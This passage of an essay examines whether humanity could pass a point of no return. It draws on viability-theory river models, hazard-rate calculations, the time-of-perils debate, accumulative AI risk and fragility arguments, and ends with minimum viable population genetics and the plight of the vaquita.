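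The threshold can also fall. A society at *x* = 0.3 might be safe because it can remove 0.02 per year. If a war or political paralysis halves that rate, the threshold drops to 0.2, and the society is past it without any new damage. Similarly, in Kokotajlo's example of persuasive AI, people become less able to respond, even if the danger from AI has not grown.

Someone living close to the threshold would find it hard to tell which side they were on. Under full effort, a society that starts with damage of 0.39 repairs all of it in about 74 years, while one that starts at 0.41 is ruined in about 82. After the first ten years, the damage in each has changed by less than 0.007, so an observer who could measure it only to within 0.01 could not tell whether it was rising or falling.

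### From shelters to trenches

A single number only distinguishes states inside the kernel from states outside it. In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) classify states of the Earth and its societies more finely, by what people can reach from them. They picture humanity in a small boat on a river. Parts of the river are sunlit, which means conditions there meet some agreed standard, such as the protection of human rights, and the rest is dark. If nobody rows, the boat drifts with the current, which represents what happens by default. Rowing represents deliberate action, which they call management. People can row against a slow current but not up a rapid.

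| Region | What people there can do | Is it irrecoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Stop rowing and stay in the sun for ever | No |
| Glade | Row to a shelter without leaving the sun | No |
| Lake | Stay in the sun by rowing, or reach a shelter by passing through the dark | No |
| Backwater | Stay in the sun for ever, but only by rowing again and again | No |
| Eddy | Return to the sun over and over, but never stay there | Depends on the outcome |
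| Abyss | Spend some time in the sun at best, before ending in the dark for good | Yes |
| Trench | Never reach the sun again | Yes |

The last column applies the definition of "irrecoverable" used here. Heitzig and his co-authors call a place "upstream" if people can reach a shelter from it, and "downstream" if they can reach a backwater but no shelter. Both regions include some dark water. The boat may be able to go from upstream to downstream, then to the eddies, the abysses and finally a trench, but it can never go back. The river therefore has several points of no return, and people lose something different at each.

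The abyss is the region most relevant to whether humanity could be doomed while people are still alive. In the invented example, every state with *x* between 0.4 and 1 is in an abyss when the society can remove only 0.02 per year. Conditions will remain acceptable for years, but every course of action leads to ruin. In dark water upstream, by contrast, people may be living through a terrible collapse but can still reach a shelter if they take the right actions. We therefore can't tell much about whether a situation is recoverable from how bad life is now.

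Whether an eddy is irrecoverable depends on which outcome people want to avoid. If the dark stands for civilisational collapse, people in an eddy can rebuild after every collapse but can never prevent the next one. They can't reach lasting safety, but they can still have good centuries, and someone who values those centuries would hardly call further effort futile. If the dark stands for extinction, there can be no eddies, no lakes and no dark water upstream, because nobody comes back from extinction. Everyone alive must then be in a shelter, a glade, a backwater or an abyss, and only the abyss is irrecoverable.

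### Why endless effort is not the same as a lost cause

Living in a backwater is, in one sense, a permanent loss. Heitzig and his co-authors give the example of a "machine world" in which humanity controls nature down to the smallest detail. People have changed the ecosystem irreversibly and can never again leave it unmanaged, but they can keep conditions good for as long as they go on managing it. Apart from the work and the worry, their future may be as valuable as life in a shelter. Their situation is not irrecoverable by the definition used here, because they can still act to bring about a good future.

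The invented example also shows that the difference between a backwater and safer places may be small. Suppose the damage is below 0.4. If the society can repair it completely, it can then stop making repairs, because zero damage doesn't grow. If a trace always remains, it will grow by 5 per cent a year, and the society will have to keep repairing it for ever. The society can be equally prosperous in both cases.

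People who pass from upstream to downstream lose the chance to ever stop intervening. Heitzig and his co-authors consider how this could happen in climate policy. Regulating the energy market for a time might change the economy so much that governments could later remove the regulations. If they delay too long, however, only permanent regulation might work. That would be a real point of no return, but the task would still be possible as long as governments kept regulating.

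Still, people in a backwater or a lake have to keep paddling, because the boat drifts into the dark if the paddle breaks. Those in a lake must choose between staying in the sun and paddling on, or passing through the dark to reach the shelter. Changing the world's energy system could require such a choice if it made people in poorer countries worse off for a while. Kittel and colleagues distinguish lakes where people can postpone the decision indefinitely from lakes where the current will soon carry them past the route to the shelter. In the second kind, people who wait too long will have to paddle forever to stay in the sun.

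Many irreversible steps do no great harm. Heitzig and his co-authors use "port" for an area in which the boat can move freely between any two places, and some ports are connected by a rapid that runs only one way. People might take the rapid because the port at the other end is nicer, even though it leaves them fewer places to go. The paper's possible examples include clearing land for industrial agriculture, which may make people better off but reduces their later options by destroying species. To show that humanity has lost its future, one would therefore have to show both that it can never undo what it has done and that nothing good remains within reach.

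### What these models cannot show

Heitzig and his co-authors say they chose their examples for simplicity, not realism. One example uses an existing model of the world's carbon before industrialisation, divided among the sea, the land and the air. By default, people take carbon from the land at a certain rate, and management can halve that rate. The researchers then set limits on the amount of carbon in each place, using numbers they call quite arbitrary. With those limits, people can reach a shelter from anywhere.

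This result depends heavily on what counts as acceptable. If the standard had required more carbon on land than remains there when nobody intervenes, there would have been no shelter, and every state would have been downstream or in an abyss or trench. A stricter standard could therefore have made a safe world count as hopeless, even with the same carbon cycle and available actions. Two people who disagree about which conditions are tolerable can use the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether the situation is hopeless.

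Errors in the equations matter as much. In the invented example, the threshold is the most damage that effort can remove in a year, divided by the growth rate. If damage grows at 3 per cent a year instead of 5, the threshold is about 0.67, and a society with damage at 0.5 can save itself with the same effort that would fail at 5 per cent. The society would therefore need to know the growth rate as well as the damage to know that it was doomed. Physics supplies the corresponding numbers for an asteroid, but nobody has equations that describe how wars, pandemics, governments and technologies will affect one another over centuries.

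Even with good equations, the regions would be hard to compute. Kittel and colleagues computed them for a model with three variables: the carbon in the atmosphere, the size of the economy and the stock of knowledge about renewable energy. Their method divides the possible states into a grid. With 100 values for each variable, the grid has a million cells for three variables, but ten variables, which would still describe humanity very crudely, would require 10^20 cells.

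The most serious gap is in the list of actions. The model that Kittel and colleagues used has only two: accepting lower economic growth and speeding up the change to renewable energy. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a state outside the viability kernel with two policies may be well inside it with three. People also invent new options. A society in 1900 could not have listed antibiotics or spacecraft, and we cannot list what people will be able to do in 2100. Researchers can calculate that none of the listed actions will work, as climate researchers do when they work out the last date on which starting to cut emissions at a given speed would still meet a temperature limit. To conclude that nothing will ever work, they would also need a reason to think that no action missing from the list could help.

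The list can also be too generous. The picture of a single boat treats humanity as one crew that can row in any direction it chooses, but real governments may refuse to cooperate. The kernel may be large if U contains every policy that all governments could adopt together, and much smaller if U contains only what one country can do alone or what existing governments are likely to agree to. The mathematics works equally well with any of these lists, so we have to choose one on other grounds. Someone who says that humanity has passed a point of no return may mean only that governments will not do what is necessary, in which case persuading them may still save the species.

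## When accumulating risks create a threshold and when they do not

People who expect humanity to die out sooner or later often combine two arguments. The first is that a modest risk becomes a large one if people run it repeatedly. The second is that each crisis leaves the world weaker, until one comes that it can no longer withstand. Both repeated risk and accumulating damage can make extinction likely, but only accumulating damage can create a point of no return.

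Russian roulette shows the difference. A player puts one bullet in a revolver with six chambers. If he spins the cylinder before every shot, the risk is one in six each time, and the hundredth shot is no more dangerous than the first. If he never spins it again, the risk rises to one in five, then one in four and so on, because he is using up the empty chambers. If he survives five shots and has to take a sixth, it will certainly kill him.

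### When probability adds up

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in a period, given survival up to its start. Suppose it is the same in every period, and call it *r*. The chance of getting through the first period is 1 − *r*. Those who get through it have the same chance of getting through the second, so the chance of surviving both is (1 − *r*)². The chance of surviving *n* periods is

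*S*(*n*) = (1 − *r*)^*n*

Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at one in six for the coming century. If the risk stayed at that level, which he doesn't claim, the chance of escaping such a catastrophe would halve about every 3.8 centuries (ln 2 / ln(6/5)). It would be about 16 per cent after ten centuries and about 1 in 83 million after a hundred.

These figures do not imply a date after which it is too late to save humanity, even though they look hopeless. If humanity survives the next ten centuries, the people alive then will have the same 16 per cent chance of surviving another ten that we have now, because they will have inherited nothing that makes their position worse than ours.

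Later generations' efforts will also be worth as much as ours. Suppose one generation halves the risk in its own century, from one in six to one in twelve. Its chance of surviving the century rises from 83 to 92 per cent, and the chance of reaching any later date rises by a tenth. The chance of surviving the next ten centuries, for example, rises from 16.2 to 17.8 per cent. A generation living a thousand years later could improve its own prospects by as much.

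At a constant risk *r* per period, humanity will eventually die out or meet some other existential catastrophe, because the probability of avoiding one for *n* periods, (1 − *r*)^*n*, approaches zero as *n* grows. That would have been true from the beginning, so it cannot mark a moment when humanity lost its chance of survival.

Nobody knows the rate, and survivors would have some reason to think it was low. For example, suppose we give equal odds to a constant risk of one in six per century and a constant risk of one in a thousand. Humanity would have a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries at the higher rate and a 99 per cent chance at the lower. People alive after ten centuries should therefore think there is about an 86 per cent chance that the lower rate is the true one. They would be more hopeful than we are, even though the risk per century had not changed.

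### Which hazard rates allow lasting survival

The hazard rate need not stay constant. If it is *r*₁ in the first century, *r*₂ in the second and so on, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is

*S*(*n*) = (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ)

Humanity has some chance of lasting forever only if this product approaches a limit above zero as we include more centuries. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r* when *r* is small. So if no century brings certain catastrophe, the limit is above zero exactly when the hazard rates have a finite sum.

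For humanity to have a chance of lasting survival, the risk must therefore fall towards zero fast enough. Suppose the rate starts at one in six per century and halves every century. The rates then add up to 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 + …, which is 1/3, and the chance of lasting survival is about 70 per cent. If the rate instead falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its original level in successive centuries, it still approaches zero, but the sum grows without limit and the chance of lasting survival is zero.

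| Hazard rate, starting at one in six | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 16% | 1 in 83 million | Practically nil | 0 |
| Falls to 1/*n* of its first level in century *n* | 60% | 41% | 28% | 0 |
| Halves every century | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The middle row shows that humanity could have a very long future even with a zero chance of lasting for ever. If the risk fell as it does in that row, humanity would have a 28 per cent chance of surviving for 100,000 years.

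If the risk of extinction halves every century, most of the danger comes early. Humanity's chance of lasting survival is 70 per cent at the start and rises to 84 per cent if it gets through the first century. Later generations are therefore safer than earlier ones, and humanity moves away from a point of no return.

### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high now also expect it to fall. The idea goes back to Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some would learn to limit that power and survive this "time of perils", while others would perish. The philosopher David Thorstad examines the idea in *High risk, low reward*. He defines the time of perils hypothesis as the view that existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives.

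Thorstad mainly asks how much reducing existential risk is worth. He starts by assuming that every century of human existence has the same risk, *r*, and the same value, *v*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries, whereas at 0.1 per cent it is worth almost a thousand. If people can reduce the risk only in their own century, even eliminating it is worth no more than one additional century. The high risk that seems to make protection urgent also makes it likely that a later catastrophe will soon destroy whatever people have protected.

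The time of perils would change this, because people who survived it would have a long future ahead of them. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, for dangerous periods of different lengths. The table shows his figures for the case in which the risk later drops to 0.1 per cent per century, and adds the chance of surviving the dangerous period.

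| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 16 centuries of human life |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 8.3 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 2.8 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 0.4 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 1 in 70,000 | 0.1 centuries |

Thorstad compares the short and long periods to two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One has to get through a weekend, and the other a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a great deal on safety. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, so Thorstad thinks he should spend his resources on living as happily as he can.

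This is close to an argument that effort is futile, but it depends on the assumption that people can lower the risk for only one day, or one century, at a time. If the second person had a chance of removing the danger altogether, it would be well worth looking for a way to do so. Thorstad also considers actions that lower the risk in every century at once. With a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, cutting it by 10 per cent in all centuries is worth only five ninths of a century, but cutting it by 90 per cent is worth 45 centuries. He doubts that anything people do today could have such a large effect on the distant future.

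The hypothesis therefore helps only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low, and Thorstad finds no convincing argument that both will be true. Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming wise, and Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why wisdom should increase quickly or how it would reduce the risk so much. On unity, he points out that several countries contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population. If one of them began to count everyone's safety as its own, the number of people it cared about would rise at most twentyfold. Thorstad thinks this could not reduce the risk nearly enough.

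Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid or a supervolcano, since neither is likely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, a tiny part of his one in six for all risks. Most of that one in six comes from human-made dangers such as engineered diseases and misaligned AI, which might also reach a colony on Mars. Colonies around distant stars would be better protected, but founding them will take many millennia.

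Thorstad takes more seriously an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020). As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they should spend a larger share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model the existential risk at a given time is

risk = δ × *C*^ε × *H*^(−β)

Here *C* is the output of consumer goods, *H* is the output of safety, and the other symbols are constants. If ε and β are both 1, for example, and consumption grows by 1 per cent a year while safety grows by 3 per cent, the risk falls by about 2 per cent a year. If it kept falling at that pace, the total risk over all future years would be finite, and humanity would have some chance of lasting indefinitely. Aschenbrenner proves that, under certain conditions, the best division of labour between the two sectors drives the risk towards zero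 quickly enough for this.

Thorstad has several doubts about this. Most people who think the risk is high blame new technology rather than consumption, and in the model technology helps to produce both consumer goods and safety. Safety research can also create dangers. A method for deflecting asteroids could be used to send one towards the Earth, and Ord thinks this makes such research a bad idea. Finally, the proof assumes that society divides its labour in the best possible way. Real countries may not do this, because each would prefer to let others pay for everyone's protection. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspects, without having checked, that the result depends mainly on the assumptions that safety research reduces risk exponentially and does so fast enough.

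These criticisms show that nobody has made a good case for a short time of perils, but they do not show that the risk will stay high. Thorstad also leaves out one of the main arguments for the hypothesis, that advanced AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage all the other risks. He says a paper of that length could not deal with the questions it raises.

Even if the hypothesis is right, a low but constant risk still adds up. At 0.1 per cent per century, the chance of survival halves about every 69,000 years. But whether the rate falls or stays high, later generations would be less able to lower it than earlier ones only if something got worse from one generation to the next.

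### When damage adds up

Accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken a society until a shock it once could have absorbed destroys it. An invented example shows how this raises the hazard rate. Suppose that each year a society has a 1 in 100 chance of meeting a shock of size 100 or more, and a 1 in 20 chance of meeting one of size 20 or more. If it can absorb any shock smaller than 100, it has a 61 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. If small disruptions then wear it down until it can absorb only shocks smaller than 20, its chance of lasting another fifty years drops to 8 per cent, even though the shocks are no larger or more frequent than before.

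If a shock of size 25 then destroys the society, people might call the shock the catastrophe, even though the society would once have survived it. This case resembles Cotton-Barratt and Ord's first dictatorship, which had done most of the damage before the supervolcano erupted.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies this idea to AI. She calls the usual view, in which a superintelligent system with the wrong goal causes an abrupt disaster, the "decisive" hypothesis. She quotes Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that are bad in sum. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that interact and weaken society over time, until another event causes an irreversible collapse.

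The two hypotheses differ in how the damage spreads. A superintelligence could reach almost every part of society at once, and each resource it gained would help it gain more. In the accumulative case, separate AI systems harm particular parts of society, such as markets or news media, and the effects spread through the connections between those parts. In Kasirzadeh's example, a government expands surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken with each round.

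She illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. Convincing forgeries have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Criminals can take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people riot, and their distrust of official information makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

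The scenario explains how individually survivable harms could combine, but it isn't evidence that they will. The least supported step is the last one, from worldwide disorder to a collapse that people can never reverse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19's disruption of economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is evidence that disruption can spread across the world, but not that people cannot recover from it.

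Kasirzadeh also refers to power cuts in which one station's failure spread through an electrical grid, and to trading errors that set off chains of automatic responses. These are real examples of spreading failures, but each involved one system, which people elsewhere could still help to repair. No one has observed the economy, politics and armed forces of the whole world failing together.

Kasirzadeh leaves the value of the threshold to future research, along with the question of which warning signs would show that a society was approaching it. The accumulative hypothesis therefore suggests that a point of no return might exist, but does not yet provide a way to tell whether humanity has passed it. Critics might object that this makes the idea too complicated to use. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real, and is a reason to monitor how harms combine rather than ignore them.

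### The fragile world hypothesis

Kasirzadeh is concerned with harms, but useful inventions might weaken society too. Bostrom compared technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones have mixed effects, and a black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that a civilisation could be in danger even if the urn contains no black balls, because white and grey ones can add up to a system too fragile to last. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse will become almost certain.

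The mathematics is the same as for repeated risks, except that the probabilities are multiplied across components instead of centuries. If a system needs all of its *N* parts and each fails independently with probability *F*, the chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − *F*)^*N*. If *F* is 1 per cent, a system of ten parts fails about 10 per cent of the time and a system of a hundred parts about 63 per cent.

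Backups can reverse this result. If each of the hundred parts has an independent backup that also fails 1 per cent of the time, the system fails only about 1 per cent of the time. But the backups have to be independent. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers that had tried to reduce their supply risks discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the tsunami had shut down. Later research on firms in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the chain.

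Failure creates a point of no return only if people cannot go back to a simpler system. A traditional family farm depended on a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours if it lost either. A modern farm may depend on satellites, specialised computer chips and remote servers. If the servers fail for good, the farmer cannot simply return to the old methods, because the old equipment is gone and the people who knew how to use it have retired. Manheim suggests that a weakness could go unnoticed until society was four or five steps past the last safe system, which would then take too long to rebuild.

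He says the hypothesis would fail if new technology made every critical system more robust rather than just more efficient, if society became rich enough to easily afford enough spare capacity, or if people became good at finding weaknesses in advance. The hypothesis also requires failures to spread from one system to another or to share a cause, since several unrelated failures are very unlikely to happen at once.

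Manheim expects companies to spend too little on robustness because a company that fails can lose no more than it has, while the people who depended on it bear the rest of the losses. The company therefore has no financial reason to prevent those further losses. The same applies to countries if part of the harm falls abroad.

There is good evidence that modern firms share hidden dependencies and that a single failure can affect many of them. There is much weaker evidence that fragility will keep growing until complete collapse is nearly certain. A shortage of car paint tells us little about whether civilisation could end, and Manheim thinks the danger is probably not yet critical. Computer networks are a clear counterexample to any general rule that complex systems are fragile, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. Manheim replies that such designs protect only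 against the failures engineers expect.

### When protection and crisis management make things worse

The harm a shock does also depends on the condition of the society it hits. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) object to the usual focus on single events that could directly kill everyone. They argue that researchers should study hazards together with society's vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that let a hazard do harm, and its exposures, which determine how much a hazard can reach. For example, an ordinary drought might become a global danger if most of the world's grain came from the region it struck.

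They claim that efforts to reduce direct dangers may make humanity more susceptible to indirect ones. A levee, for example, holds back ordinary floods, so people build houses behind it, and a flood high enough to overtop it then does more damage than it would have before the levee was built. Manheim makes a similar argument about machines. Moderate spending on safety makes failures rarer without eliminating them, so people keep adding to the system between failures, and the next failure affects a larger and more interconnected one.

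The United Nations also distinguishes hazards from vulnerabilities. *What could go wrong?*, a survey of possible crises, describes a 2023 report by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction on hazards that could escalate into global or existential catastrophes when combined with corresponding vulnerabilities. The report relied on a literature review and expert surveys, which can identify dangerous combinations but cannot establish how often they would end in a collapse.

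A crisis can also use up the means of solving it. The term "derailment risk", which dates from 2023, refers to this. If floods and failed harvests take up a government's money and attention, it has less of both for cutting the emissions that make such disasters worse. The society in the previous section, whose damage grows by 5 per cent a year, had a threshold of 0.6 when it could remove 0.03 units of damage per year. Now suppose it has to spend part of its effort on coping with the damage already done, so that it can remove only 0.03 − 0.02*x* per year when the damage is *x*. It can then keep up only if

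0.05*x* < 0.03 − 0.02*x*

The threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.43. At a damage level of 0.5, the society would recover completely in about 36 years if coping took none of its effort. Because coping does take effort, the society is ruined in about 30 years, even if it does everything it can. The numbers are invented, and the size of the effect in a real society would depend on how much of its effort a crisis consumed.

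Several crises may drain the same resources. The forum page *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* defines a "global polycrisis" as crises in several global systems that become causally entangled and seriously worsen humanity's prospects. A war that raises food prices, for example, may leave governments with less money to respond to an epidemic. Entanglement makes the outcome harder to predict, but it creates a point of no return only if people can no longer relieve one crisis without worsening another.

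### Societies also learn

The main objection to all these arguments is that crises can make societies stronger. After a bridge collapses, engineers design the next one differently, and after a famine, a government may start storing grain. If a society gains more resilience from each crisis than it loses, damage does not accumulate.

The invented society that can absorb shocks smaller than 100 illustrates this balance. Suppose every small shock reduces that capacity by 5. If repairs and better preparation restore 4 after each shock, the capacity will fall to 50 after fifty shocks. If they add 6, it will rise to 150. An observer who recorded only the losses would find them identical in both cases and might predict collapse in both.

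Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. In her diagram of the accumulative path, the severity of the disruption rises and falls, but each recovery undoes only part of the damage. The diagram illustrates her hypothesis and is not based on measurements, so it is not evidence of whether real societies recover fully or only in part. Nobody has measured the resilience of the whole world in a way that would answer that question.

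However, people learn most easily from disasters that are frequent enough to remember and small enough to survive. Manheim's argument about rare failures is serious because it describes a system whose users have few chances to learn before a failure becomes very large. Learning also cannot reverse some losses, such as the extinction of a species or the burning of easily accessible coal.

Accumulating damage creates a point of no return when it exceeds what people can repair by any available means, or when it destroys something necessary that they cannot replace. If they can still repair the damage or find a substitute, they are in greater danger than before but can save themselves.

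### A series of collapses

Both kinds of accumulation appear in a simple model of repeated collapse, using invented figures. Suppose each civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of reaching lasting safety before it collapses. After the first collapse, survivors have a 90 per cent chance of rebuilding a civilisation like the one they lost. That chance falls to 70 per cent after the second collapse and 50 per cent after the third. After the fourth it is zero, perhaps because earlier civilisations have used up something irreplaceable.

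We can work out humanity's prospects by starting from the end. The fourth civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of reaching safety, since nobody can rebuild if it fails. The third has the same 50 per cent chance of succeeding itself. If it collapses, there is a 50 per cent chance that a fourth civilisation follows, which again has a 50 per cent chance:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625

Repeating the calculation with the other recovery chances gives the prospects at the start of the second and first civilisations.

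| Civilisation | Chance of ever reaching safety, at its start | Chance of rebuilding if it collapses | Chance of ever reaching safety, just after its collapse | Share of its starting prospects lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 82% | 90% | 65% | 21% |
| Second | 72% | 70% | 44% | 39% |
| Third | 63% | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| Fourth | 50% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

On Greaves's definition, which collapse counts as the existential catastrophe depends on α, the fraction of the future's expected value that an event must remove. If we treat reaching safety as the only thing of value, the earliest collapse to qualify is the first when α is 20 per cent, the second when it is 30 per cent, and the third when it is 50 per cent. When α is 90 per cent, only the fourth qualifies. People who agreed about every probability in the table could therefore still disagree about when the catastrophe happened.

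Looking at one event at a time can also hide a large total loss. With α at 65 per cent, none of the first three collapses is an existential catastrophe. Yet after the third, humanity's chance of reaching safety has fallen from 82 to 25 per cent, a loss of 70 per cent of its original prospects. This supports Kasirzadeh's complaint that focusing on decisive events can miss a gradual loss.

Each collapse is worse than the last because the chance of recovery keeps falling. If the chance of rebuilding were always 90 per cent, every civilisation would start with a 91 per cent chance that humanity eventually reached safety, and every collapse would reduce that chance by a tenth. The survivors of the hundredth collapse would be no worse off than the survivors of the first, as with the constant hazard rate.

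Learning would reduce the damage from early collapses more than from later ones, because better judgement is of little use to survivors who never manage to rebuild. Suppose every civilisation after the first learns from its predecessors and has a 70 per cent chance of reaching safety instead of 50. The first collapse then removes 12 per cent of humanity's prospects rather than 21, while the third removes 57 per cent rather than 60.

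The only point of no return in the table is the fourth collapse, because the example sets the chance of rebuilding after it to zero. If survivors of the third collapse raised their chance of rebuilding from 50 to 60 per cent, humanity's chance of ever reaching safety would still rise from 25 to 30 per cent.

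## How few people could still save the species

In the model of repeated collapse, the fourth collapse is final because the survivors can never rebuild a civilisation. The species might still last for a very long time if enough people were left to have children. The most literal threshold for the end of humanity is therefore the minimum number of survivors needed for the species to continue.

In conservation biology, a minimum viable population is the smallest population with a stated chance of surviving for a stated time. In 1981 the ecologist Mark Shaffer proposed a 99 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years. Other biologists have used a weaker standard of 95 per cent over a century. A population with that chance in every century would have only a 60 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years.

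A population just below the minimum viable size is only slightly worse off than one just above it. If 1,000 animals have a 99 per cent chance of surviving, 990 have almost the same chance. Yet *Living on the edge*, which models the decline of the Neanderthals, calls the minimum viable population "the point of no return beyond which extinction will certainly occur". Its model counts a population as extinct once it falls below 5,000, so it can estimate how soon the Neanderthals would have fallen to that number, but not whether the last 5,000 would have died out.

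### Why small populations die out

A small population can die out through bad luck alone. If a group has only four children in a generation, there is a one in eight chance that all four are the same sex and the group can have no grandchildren. With twenty children, the chance is about 1 in 500,000. Biologists call such accidents of birth and death demographic stochasticity. A drought or an epidemic is also more dangerous to a small population, especially if everyone lives in the same valley.

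Inbreeding is a slower danger. Most people carry some harmful mutations that do little damage because their other copy of the gene works. Relatives often carry the same mutations, so their children are more likely to inherit two faulty copies. The resulting loss of health and fertility is called inbreeding depression. Natural selection is also weaker in a small group, because luck has more influence on who leaves children. A mildly harmful mutation can therefore spread until nobody has a working copy of the gene to pass on.

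The survivors may also be too scattered to find mates, or too few to hunt or defend themselves together. Biologists call this an Allee effect. If it is strong enough, a population below a critical size shrinks until it disappears. That size is the closest thing to a literal point of no return, but it applies only to a population that nobody helps. *Population control methods in stochastic extinction and outbreak scenarios* covers ways of managing a population to prevent this kind of extinction.

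In 1986, Michael Gilpin and Michael Soulé described how these dangers reinforce one another in an "extinction vortex". Suppose a storm kills half the animals on an island. The rest have to mate with closer relatives, so their young are weaker and fewer survive. The population shrinks again, and a smaller storm could now wipe it out. *Genetic load and extinction in peripheral populations* simulated part of this process, using populations that began in perfect health and gradually accumulated harmful mutations. Smaller populations tended to accumulate more, which made them smaller still and more likely to die out by chance.

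### The 50/500 rule

The best-known minimum comes from the geneticist Ian Franklin, who proposed in 1980 that a population needs an effective size of 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. The effective size is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate. It is usually much smaller than the headcount, often about a tenth of it in wild animals, because some individuals are too young or too old to breed and others leave no offspring.

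Inbreeding increases by about 1/(2*N*) per generation, where *N* is the effective population size. Animal breeders had found that livestock could usually tolerate an increase of 1 per cent per generation, which corresponds to an *N* of 50. The figure of 500 is an estimate, based on measurements of bristles on fruit flies, of the effective size at which new mutations add genetic variation as fast as chance removes it.

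| Effective size | Increase in inbreeding per generation | Genetic variety left after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 60% |
| 50 | 1% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | 99.9% |

Some geneticists have since proposed raising both numbers. Russell Lande argued in 1995 that the 500 should be 5,000, because most new mutations are harmful and only about a tenth of the genetic variation they add is useful. In 2014 Richard Frankham and colleagues recommended raising the 50 to at least 100 and the 500 to at least 1,000. Others defended the original figures.

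None of these numbers marks a point of no return, because the damage also depends on how long the population stays small. A population of 100 people growing by 2 per cent a year would reach 10,000 after about 233 years, and it would lose little more genetic variety once it was large. No single minimum could be right for every species either, since species differ in how fast they breed, how much their numbers vary from year to year and how many harmful mutations they carry.

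### Animals that came down to a few

The vaquita, a porpoise that lives only in the northern Gulf of California, is nearly extinct. Vaquitas drown in gillnets, walls of netting that fishermen hang in the water to catch shrimp and totoaba, a fish whose swim bladder can sell for as much as 10,000 dollars. By 2022 only about ten vaquitas remained, and some people argued that inbreeding would drive the species extinct even if the gillnets were removed.

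Robinson, Kyriazis and colleagues (2022), in *The critically endangered vaquita is not doomed to extinction by inbreeding depression*, tested that argument. They sequenced the genomes of 20 vaquitas and used them to simulate the species' future. Vaquitas had been rare for a very long time, which had left them with few hidden harmful mutations. The species died out in 6 per cent of the simulations if all gillnet fishing stopped, and in 62 per cent if it fell by 80 per cent. Both cases started with the same number of animals, so the species' survival did not depend on that number alone. NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency, pointed out that these findings contradict the claim that the vaquita will go extinct whether or not gillnetting ends.

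People have not removed the nets. *Quedan menos de 10 vaquitas marinas. ¿Se puede salvar la especie?* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that the latest count found fewer than ten vaquitas. *Salven a la vaquita marina* (El Financiero, 2026) reports that Mexico's government, partly to help fishing communities, has reduced the area where it bans gillnets by about 86 per cent, to 1,562 square kilometres. If the vaquita dies out, people will have caused its extinction while it could still have recovered.

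A larger population can be in worse genetic condition than a smaller one. *Whole Genome Analyses of the Endangered Northern Abalone (Haliotis kamtschatkana)* contrasts the vaquita with the Southern resident killer whales of the Pacific. About 70 of these whales remain, seven times the number of vaquitas, but inbreeding has damaged their health enough to prevent a recovery. Humans might resemble the killer whales more than the vaquitas, because a population of eight billion can contain many rare harmful mutations, and the survivors of a sudden collapse would carry some of them.

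Other species have survived very small numbers, though not always in good condition:

- The Devils Hole pupfish, which lives in a single pool in the Nevada desert, fell to 38 individuals in 2007 and 35 in 2013. Tian, Patton and colleagues (2022), in *Severe inbreeding, increased mutation load and gene loss-of-function*, found extreme inbreeding and an increased number of potentially harmful mutations.
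- A burrowing rodent in Patagonia declined by 99.7 per cent to an effective size of fewer than 300 females. Chan, Anderson and Hadly (2006), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck*, concluded from ancient DNA that it then survived for at least 2,000 years with very little genetic variety.
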